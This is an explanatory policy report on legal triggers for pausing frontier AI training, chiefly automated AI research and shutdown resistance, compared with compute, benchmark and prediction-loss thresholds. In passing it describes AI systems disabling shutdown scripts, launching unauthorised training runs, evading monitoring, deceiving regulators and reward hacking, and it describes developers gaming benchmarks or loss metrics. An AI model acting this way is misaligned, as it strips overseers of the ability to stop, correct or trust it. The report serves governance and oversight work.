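# Pausing AI training when systems can automate AI research or resist shutdown: precursor capabilities as legal triggers

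## What a training pause is and what can set it off

A training pause is a halt to making artificial intelligence (AI) models more capable. A company can choose to pause, or a law can require it to. Some proposals would start the pause immediately. In a statement from his office, US senator Bernie Sanders said a September 2026 bill would "immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI". Other proposals would start the pause only once a condition that lawmakers set in advance is met. Policy writers call such a condition a trigger, or a tripwire. Two triggers are often proposed, AI systems that can do AI research without people and AI systems that can stop people from switching them off.

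The effect of a pause depends on which part of AI development it stops, so this section begins with how developers make a model.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It is a neural network, which consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers called weights (Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human*, 2025). Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network scores better at some task. Because developers do not program the resulting abilities directly, they have to test a model to learn what it can do, and a regulator would have to do the same.

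Developers first collect and filter data. They then pretrain the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, producing a "base model" with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Because it needs so much hardware, pretraining is the obvious stage to regulate through access to computing power. A government could require registration or a licence before a run begins.

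During the run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that moment. Checkpoints let them resume after a crash and test a partly trained model. They also give lawmakers a way to have a model examined before the run ends. But a developer who stops a run still has a model that may be usable, and can resume training it later. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted for the UK Parliament, would require a court to confiscate items including "trained or partially trained models" after a conviction for developing superintelligence, and to destroy them unless it needs them as evidence.

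Next, in post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises those they don't. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so no human has to judge it. Post-training takes less computing than pretraining. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so it is hard to name the day training ended.

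For most of the past decade, AI progress came largely from bigger training runs. More recently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have gained more by training models to reason in explicit steps and by letting them work longer on each problem. A pause on pretraining alone would still allow both methods.

Developers then connect the model to other software, often called scaffolding, which gives it tools, memory and access to the web. This can make the model more useful, and possibly more dangerous, without changing its weights.

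An AI company's own staff use a new model before the public does, and sometimes the company never releases it. If AI systems take over AI research, they will do so during this internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They note that such a system may have fewer safeguards than the public version and far more access, which may include the ability to change experimental code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that developers will use the most advanced future systems internally first.

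The law only partly covers AI systems used inside the companies that develop them. The California and New York statutes of 2025 cover internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that both leave key terms, such as "extensively", undefined. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. A proposed federal statute, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have no enforcement mechanism for a system that never leaves the company. The European Union's AI Act probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those it builds and uses solely for scientific research.

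Regulators can see a model's release to customers more easily than any other stage, and most existing duties apply at that point. Development continues after release, because companies keep fine-tuning their models, and abilities can build up over successive rounds without new pretraining. A law can still intervene after release by requiring incident reports or ordering a company to withdraw a model. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a US bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous.

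### Precursors, and three kinds of trigger

These proposals are meant to prevent a loss of human control over AI. A trigger that waited for that outcome would come too late, so the proposals use earlier ones. A precursor capability is an ability that people expect to come before the feared outcome or to make it much easier to reach. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) describes a gradient with a series of early warnings leading up to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

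That definition combines two ideas that don't always go together. An ability may be a sign that danger is near, or it may bring the danger nearer. The ControlAI draft separates "precursor skills", such as hacking and manipulation, where growing proficiency is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to superintelligence, from "accelerants", which are goals that would make superintelligence more likely or more feasible if achieved. Automated AI research is an accelerant. Pausing when a sign appears gives people time to think, while pausing work on a cause also slows the approach of the danger.

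Triggers also differ in what an official would have to examine. A capability trigger depends on what a system can do when tested. The best-known example for AI research is in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) by Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He proposed drawing the line at AI that can do all the tasks of the main capability research teams at a top AI company, or the equivalent, for a similar total cost. His alternative was AI that by any mechanism speeds up AI progress dramatically compared with 2022–2024, but testing a single model would not settle that, because it concerns the whole field. For shutdown, the matching trigger would be a test result showing that a system can defeat a stop command. The Office of Senator Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists "subverting shutdown commands"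 as a dangerous capability, whose removal a new federal agency would supervise.

A behaviour trigger depends on what a system has actually done, in a test or in use, rather than on what it is able to do. For example, an AI agent inside a company might start a training run that nobody authorised. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) says developers should have tools that would catch this. Or a model that has been told its session is about to end might disable the script that would end it. Either event could set off a behaviour trigger. A system that could do these things but never has would set off only a capability trigger. A system's propensity is how often it does what it is able to do under stated conditions, and a single incident reveals little about that.

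An activity trigger is based on the developer's conduct rather than the model's capabilities. The ControlAI draft would make it a crime to intentionally engage in automated AI research and development. The offence depends on whether AI systems set or materially influence the aims and methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each material stage. An investigator could find much of the evidence in sign-off records and interviews, without testing the model. For shutdown, the equivalent trigger would be operating a powerful model with no working way to stop it. The bill that Politico described would require companies to build the means to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, and lawmakers could create an activity trigger by forbidding further training until those means exist.

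Actual texts sometimes mix these kinds of trigger. One well-known international statement, discussed below, rules out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself" unless people expressly approve the step and help with it. The word "able" suggests that the trigger is a capability, while the approval condition suggests that it is how people supervise the work. A model that could improve itself, but whose company never lets it, would violate the rule only on the first reading. Clymer and colleagues noted a year after the statement that nobody had settled what counts as meaningful human approval.

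### What the trigger switches on

A trigger is only the "if". It does nothing until somebody attaches a consequence, and the same condition can carry very different ones.

The mildest consequence is a duty to report. Pistillo and Stix would have developers tell government AI safety institutes about precursor capabilities when they first identify them, before release. A stronger consequence is a duty to add safeguards, such as better protection against theft of the weights. A licence requirement is stronger still. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes one in a draft treaty whose trigger is computing power. Training runs above 10²² calculations would need approval and monitoring. The strongest consequence is a ban on training, which the treaty would impose above 10²⁴ calculations.

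Proposals attach nearly the full range of consequences to automated AI research. Clymer and colleagues set two thresholds for it and link them to disclosure to governments, monitoring and security measures, but say the thresholds are "communication tools, not triggers for action". Karnofsky suggests that a developer near his tripwire might need security good enough to resist strong espionage programmes, and a plan for detecting AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. The ControlAI draft sets a maximum penalty of life in prison for individuals. People who agree on what counts as automated AI research can therefore still disagree widely on policy.

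A trigger should be chosen with its consequence in mind. If it only requires a report to a safety institute, a false alarm creates some paperwork, so the condition can be early and a little vague. If it stops training, a false alarm may cost a company a great deal of money and deprive the public of useful technology, though a missed alarm could do far more harm. A pause therefore needs much more precise wording and more reliable tests than a reporting duty does, and wording that works well for one may not suit the other.

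A pause can also be a fallback for when the safeguards aren't ready, rather than an automatic response. Companies first wrote pauses into their policies in this form.

### Where the idea came from

In October 2023, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met at Ditchley Park in England for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, recommended red lines that, if crossed, would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all copies. This tied a trigger to a consequence, but the consequence was to shut down one system, not to stop the training of others.

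The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, specified the red lines. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names five things to rule out: autonomous copying or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators about any of these. The signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and they put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. They did not call for an automatic halt if a system crosses one. They also did not include a separate line for resistance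 to shutdown, though the lines on power seeking and deception nearly cover it.

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2024, supplied a mechanism that the red lines lacked. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. His example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He argues that a developer unable to protect such a model from misuse and theft should not deploy or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear. Since tests are usually easier than the real task, he also recommends a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when a model seems to be getting close to the capability.

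In his second paper, that December, Karnofsky considered which capabilities should serve as tripwires. He wanted each to rest on a plausible account of how it could cause harm, with potential damage in the tens of billions of dollars or more, and to require safeguards difficult enough to need preparation. Each should also be specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test, and might arrive fairly soon. Automated AI research was one of the six capabilities on his list. Evasion of oversight, the closest item to shutdown resistance, appeared only among further possibilities at the end, with a remark that the risks were hard to predict. Karnofsky called the list a sketch and published no detailed threat analysis to support it. He also disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies such rules would bind.

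Some critics think the conditions for a pause have already been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks readers to imagine the conditions someone might have set in 2020, such as AI showing what looks like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have since met or nearly met them, and that companies should therefore pause now. The argument depends on the imagined conditions being sound, and someone writing in 2020 might have chosen them badly. Still, the post identifies a real weakness, since companies aren't bound by conditions that nobody wrote down in time.

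In late 2023, companies began writing voluntary policies that linked capability thresholds to safeguards and allowed for a pause in development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had such policies by the time of the Carnegie papers. In 2026, legislators put the idea into draft laws, including the ControlAI bill. The UK government will not support that bill, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

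## The alternatives: outcomes, computing power, benchmark scores and prediction loss

A law meant to stop training before people lose control of AI could use a trigger other than a precursor capability. It could name the feared outcome itself, or set a limit on the computing power used in training, the model's test scores, or how well the model predicts text. All four alternatives have serious supporters, and each has some advantage over a test for automated AI research or shutdown resistance. The case for using those two precursors therefore depends partly on how serious the alternatives' flaws are.

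### Naming the outcome

The most direct law would ban building an AI that could disempower or destroy humanity. One example is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as an AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

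A definition like this never goes out of date, because it covers systems built by methods nobody has invented yet. A company also can't comply with the wording of the rule while building what the rule is meant to restrict. The definition makes the law's purpose clear, which helps judges interpret it.

Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, thinks a ban would fail if it defined the banned AI by the outcome it causes. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (Hernández, 2025) discusses proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area. Her main objection is that if the law defines AGI only by the catastrophe it leads to, nobody can show that a system meets the definition until the catastrophe has happened, and extinction would leave no one to enforce the law. She wants lawmakers to attach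 liability to a dangerous state of affairs, as they do in other risky fields. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if no deliberate breach has occurred, and in the United States exporting restricted software without a licence is an offence, whatever the exporter intended.

Taken literally, this argument proves a little less than Hernández wants. The draft treaty's definition includes the word "could", so an official can act before a system does any harm. But the official would then have to persuade a court that the system could destroy humanity, while the company's lawyers argued that it couldn't. Both sides would have to bring evidence about something else, such as the system's hacking skills, its size or its behaviour in tests. The outcome definition therefore leaves courts to choose the trigger, which they would probably do slowly and differently each time.

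TsviBT, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, asked Hernández whether fuzzy definitions are really a problem, since the legal system uses them all the time. Whether a killing was murder, for instance, depends on what the killer intended, which no one can observe directly. Hernández replied that society can absorb a wrong verdict in a murder trial. She added that murder carries a prison sentence, so people have a strong reason to avoid anything that might count as murder, whereas she expects an AI ban to take the form of product safety law, backed by fines. Companies could then treat the fines as a cost of doing business. She compared this to tax avoidance, where her rough guess is that multinationals get away with perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent.

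The point about fines depends on how the law is drafted, since the ControlAI bill provides for life imprisonment. A commenter who works in Tokyo also offered Hernández a counterexample from Japanese tax enforcement. Japan's National Tax Authority keeps its lines deliberately ambiguous and decides for itself when breaking the spirit of the law counts as breaking the law. It publishes answers to companies' questions but isn't bound by them if somebody exploits a loophole in bad faith. The commenter thought an AI authority could work the same way, but Hernández worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to another country. The two cases also differ because a tax authority can review last year's accounts and collect what it is owed, while an authority trying to prevent an irreversible event has to be right in advance.

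To get around this problem, the treaty presumes that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and above set limits on computing power aims to create superintelligence. The treaty's purpose is still defined by an outcome, but its enforcement relies on computing limits that inspectors can check.

### How a proxy drifts from its purpose

Lawyers call a number like that a proxy, meaning something easy to check that stands in for something hard to check. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, examines what happens when a proxy no longer reflects what it stands in for. It borrows the idea of misspecification from AI safety research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by racing. The system learned to score more by driving in tight circles and repeatedly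 picking up the same power-ups, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race. Similarly, a legal rule is misspecified when people can follow it, or officials can enforce it, without serving its purpose.

An imperfect proxy can still be useful. The article borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who compared a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit with an instruction to drive safely. The limit is overinclusive because some driving above it is safe, and underinclusive because some driving below it is dangerous. Drivers and police can still apply the limit far more consistently than the instruction.

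Legal definitions tend to cause trouble when the technology changes. In 1992, the US Congress passed a law on home taping that added royalties to the price of digital recording equipment. Its drafters expected digital audio tape to take over, and their definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. MP3 players, which came later, copied their music from hard drives. A federal appeals court ruled that the law didn't apply to one of the first models, and noted that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

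Sometimes an adversary deliberately looks for the gap. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it was never technically "in orbit". The Soviets did not agree to a ban with better wording until 1979.

The article recommends relying on few proxies, reviewing them often, updating them quickly and stating the rule's purpose in its text. Computing power, benchmark scores and prediction loss are all proxies for danger, so their usefulness as triggers depends on how fast each one's link to danger weakens and whether anyone would notice in time.

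### Computing power

A developer can calculate how much computing a training run will use before starting it, based on the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed actually used, and the length of the run. The draft treaty rates Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at 990 trillion operations a second. A thousand H100s running at half that speed would take about 23 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which the draft's ban on training begins.

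This makes compute the earliest of the four triggers. An official can refuse permission before the dangerous model exists, without having to get the model to show its full abilities or worry that it is hiding them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California, relies on the same 10²⁴ limit for these reasons. Scher and colleagues stress that training needs to stop before it produces a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Inspectors can also physically look for the chips.

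Hernández predicts that if safety researchers offer policymakers nothing more precise, they will choose computing power as the trigger because it is the easiest option to measure. She thinks companies would then work around it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much computing it takes to make a dangerous model, and they set their limit low on purpose. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the agreement would have banned it, though few people would now call it dangerous. A commenter on Hernández's post defended this sort of caution, arguing that a definition should start too broad and that governments can narrow it as they learn more.

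A fixed limit also allows more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls to a third each year. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to cut the limit at the same rate, from 10²⁴ operations to 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. If the limit stayed at 10²⁴, a developer could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 within it about fifteen months after R1's release. After a little over four years, 10²² operations would be enough to match a model trained at the original limit, and the agreement requires no approval or monitoring below 10²².

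Averages also don't show sudden jumps in progress. The transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. According to the same estimate, it alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, which is equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

The true rate may well be higher now than in 2024. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who believes that gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

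Reinforcement learning also weakens a compute threshold, because it adds a lot of ability with comparatively little computing. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the group dates the change in pace to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the labs' growing interest in reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the change, but it fits what the companies say about their methods.

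The draft treaty partly deals with this by setting a separate, lower limit of 10²³ operations for post-training. It counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, which would stop a company from improving an old base model without limit.

Neither threshold covers heavy use at run time. The drafters count only operations that adjust a model's weights, and a finished model adjusts none, even if it spends an hour on a problem instead of a minute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned in January 2025 that governments in the United States, Europe, Britain and China were writing or revising laws on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs were the route to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at run time.

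Events have largely supported Caputo's view. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's figures, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, and nearly all the progress came from post-training and reasoning. But pretraining started to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. A law aimed at pretraining would therefore have missed most of the progress for almost three years and then become relevant again.

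Besides setting a compute threshold, MIRI's proposal would ban research into more efficient training methods, since otherwise progress would continue by that route. In the annotated treaty, the head of the new international agency could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but keeping the change beyond thirty days would require an executive council's approval. The agency could also halt a permitted training run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities. So even in a treaty based on compute, the threshold mostly determines whose work gets examined, and someone still has to decide which research is forbidden and which capabilities are worrying.

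### Benchmark scores

A test score reflects improvements from any source, including better algorithms, more reinforcement learning and longer thinking, provided the testers let the model use them. This is an advantage over counting operations. A score is also easy to write into law, since a statute could name a test and a percentage, or a value on a combined index like Epoch's.

However, testers can measure a benchmark score only once a model exists, so by the time a result crosses the legal threshold, the company already has the system that the law was meant to prevent. Testing checkpoints during training would help, but a partly trained model hasn't been through the post-training that brings out much of its ability.

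Benchmarks also become saturated: once models get nearly everything right, the test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published research. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

ARC-AGI-3 became obsolete even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation designed this reasoning test, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, to be easy for people and hard for machines. When the foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). If a legislature had passed a law in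 March requiring a pause once any model reached 90%, the rule would have looked cautious and the pause years away.

That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%. Under the imaginary law, it would have triggered the pause on the adapted setup and missed the threshold by almost twenty points on the standard one. Both results are correct, but the adapted setup probably comes closer to what the model can do when someone makes an effort, while the standard one allows a fairer comparison between companies. A statute would have to specify which to use, and companies would have a large financial stake in the choice.

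Developers can also train a model for a test by giving it practice on similar problems, which raises its score more than its general ability. A company that wants good publicity is tempted to do this, but a legal trigger would reverse the incentive, because a low score would help the company avoid a pause.

A model that solves every puzzle in ARC-AGI-3 is clearly good at working out unfamiliar rules, but its score doesn't show whether people could lose control of it. A legislator worried that a model could run an AI laboratory or evade its operators would do better to test for those abilities.

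### Prediction loss

The newest candidate comes from inside the AI companies. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and engineers score it by the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. They take the negative logarithm of that probability and average it over a large body of text that the model hasn't seen:

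loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so engineers often call the loss "log-perplexity". A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing each time between two equally likely options.

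GPT-4 had about 100,000 tokens to choose from. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, says that identifying the right one without any prediction takes about 16 bits of information. With predictions from a model that has a perplexity of 2, it takes only one bit per token. Researchers describe a good predictor as a good compressor because better predictions reduce the number of bits needed to encode a text.

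Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most of what people call intelligence in these systems comes from this one process. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published on 22 November, reports OpenAI's loss figures and argues that the industry should use the measure for shared safety standards. It proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing.

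On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman turned this into a public appeal. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", though it also says continuing to build smarter AI is imperative. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would have to put safeguards in place before each step up, with Pachocki's perplexity measure suggested for tracking those steps.

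Loss has several advantages as a trigger. Engineers can measure it throughout pretraining, long before there is a finished product to test. It falls when a company finds a better algorithm as well as when it buys more chips, so a limit based on loss doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, as a compute threshold does. It also has no maximum score for models to reach. Pachocki adds that it works however much of the development process AI has taken over, which is important if the worry is that AI will be doing the research. Loss is also changing fast enough to be worth watching. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before.

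Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity on the text OpenAI uses reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. If the figures are natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2. Yudkowsky responded, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. A limit on loss is therefore a good way to halt further progress for now, but a poor way to stop training before a particular capability appears.

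Prediction loss is hard to compare between companies. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would fix this, but the labs would still need a common text to measure it on. OpenAI used code from its private codebase, which it can hardly share with rivals, and a lab could train on any text that everyone can see.

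Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site Ifeng set out the three drawbacks in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

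His first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's models show how much that matters. GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. The later reasoning model o3 scores 149 with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The most awkward case for Pachocki is GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

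Kaplan's second objection is that a company could very easily cheat by adjusting its training so that the loss came out worse while the model stayed just as capable. This is the reverse of ordinary benchmark gaming, and probably easier, because making a number worse requires no particular skill.

The third is that if governments or labs capped pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Ifeng reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on loss could lead to models that are about as capable but somewhat less trustworthy.

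Both men work for companies that the limit would bind, so neither is a neutral judge of which measure is fairest. But some independent evidence supports Kaplan's first point. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. When the perplexity of the underlying base model stayed the same, their scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that carries over to the leading companies, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially since a cap would push companies to work harder on other ways to improve their models, which would make the slowdown smaller.

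A halving is still useful to people who want more time. According to Ifeng, Kaplan would track the measure alongside the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last of these measures progress towards automated AI R&D, and evading monitoring is closely related to resisting shutdown. Lorica, who writes about AI for businesses, came to a similar view and plans to track how much of the work of building new models is done by AI.

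The ratings below are judgements about how each trigger would perform if a law used it alone to stop training.

| Trigger | Earliness | Measurability | Resistance to gaming | Link to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome definition | Poor. Proof comes with the harm, unless officials rely on other evidence | Poor. No test can settle it | Good in wording, weaker if the only penalty is a fine | Very strong. It names the danger |
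| Computing power | Very good. Known before training starts | Good. Chips, speed and time | Fair. Companies can switch to better algorithms, reinforcement learning or longer run time | Weak, and weaker each year |
| Benchmark score | Poor. Needs a trained model, or at best a checkpoint | Good until the test saturates, but sensitive to the setup | Poor. Developers can train for the test or underperform on it | Fair. Measures ability, though seldom the dangerous kind |
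| Prediction loss | Good. Visible throughout pretraining | Good within one company, poor between companies | Poor. Worsening the number costs almost nothing | Fair. Follows general ability but misses reinforcement learning |

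## The argument for using these two capabilities

An outcome definition takes effect too late, and computing power, benchmark scores and prediction loss all measure something other than the abilities that worry lawmakers. The argument for using automated AI R&D and shutdown resistance instead has five premises:

1. A restriction has to take effect while people can still apply it.
2. Automated AI R&D may shorten the time people have left to react.
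3. A system that can avoid being switched off takes away the remedy itself.
4. Both abilities appear before the worst outcomes.
5. People can recognise both in time.

Economists and AI researchers disagree about premise 2, and premise 4 is false for some serious dangers.

### Acting while people still can

Aviation regulators make later flights safer by finding the causes of crashes and changing the rules. A permanent loss of control over AI might not allow a second attempt, so Hernández wants the law to target the features that make a catastrophe possible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments have to prepare their measures in advance, because AI progress could outpace ordinary policymaking once AI systems were driving it.

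Acting early has drawbacks. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that slowing AI could hold back economic growth and new cures for diseases. But they also see a danger in having no plan. If something alarming happens, politicians under pressure may choose a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres. Agreeing beforehand on what would trigger a pause makes that less likely.

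Premise 1 is hard to dispute where the harm is irreversible, but it supports any early trigger, including a compute threshold. It therefore can't show by itself that lawmakers should choose these two capabilities.

### Whether automated research would speed up AI

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Fist and colleagues point out that the letter didn't justify its claim that automation would be dangerous. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, try to justify that claim.

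They first estimate how many human researchers AI could match. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and they estimate that a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do one human researcher's daily work. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models do.

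Those AI researchers would then build better AI researchers, and so on. If this loop compressed years of progress into months or less, the result would be what Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion. What pushes against it is that research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Economists often describe that contest with an equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, λ is how much extra labour helps, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, because better software supplies more research labour. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so as the software improves, progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, and progress speeds up when r is above 1.

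Chan and colleagues take their figures from a 2025 study of three areas of AI research, which put r between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, a difference of 0.39. With that difference, each doubling of software quality would raise the pace of progress by about 31%, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. If the first took 4.5 months, roughly as long as recent doublings, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take five weeks.

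That result is much less certain than it looks. The study's 90% ranges for r were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three areas r could easily be below 1. The data also come from years when companies were buying far more chips, and some of the progress attributed to research in the study may have come from the chips. On the other hand, most such estimates leave out gains from post-training and better scaffolding, and including them would raise r.

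The equation also leaves out several possible bottlenecks. AI researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily a lab can replace experiments with thinking. In their main model the two were good substitutes, so a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion. In a second model, which allowed for experiments growing along with the largest training runs, they were barely substitutes, so more AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. The answer depends on whether labs can learn from small experiments what will work at full scale, and only the companies have much evidence about that.

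Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can generate their own training data where a computer can check the answers, as it often can in AI research, but checking an answer in biology may require waiting for an experiment.

Training time also limits how fast AI self-improvement could accelerate, since a frontier training run can take three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows mathematically that if each improvement led to twice as much improvement in the next generation, the extra progress could double only about once per development cycle, even with unlimited research effort. To go faster, a company would have to shorten the cycle, perhaps by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training.

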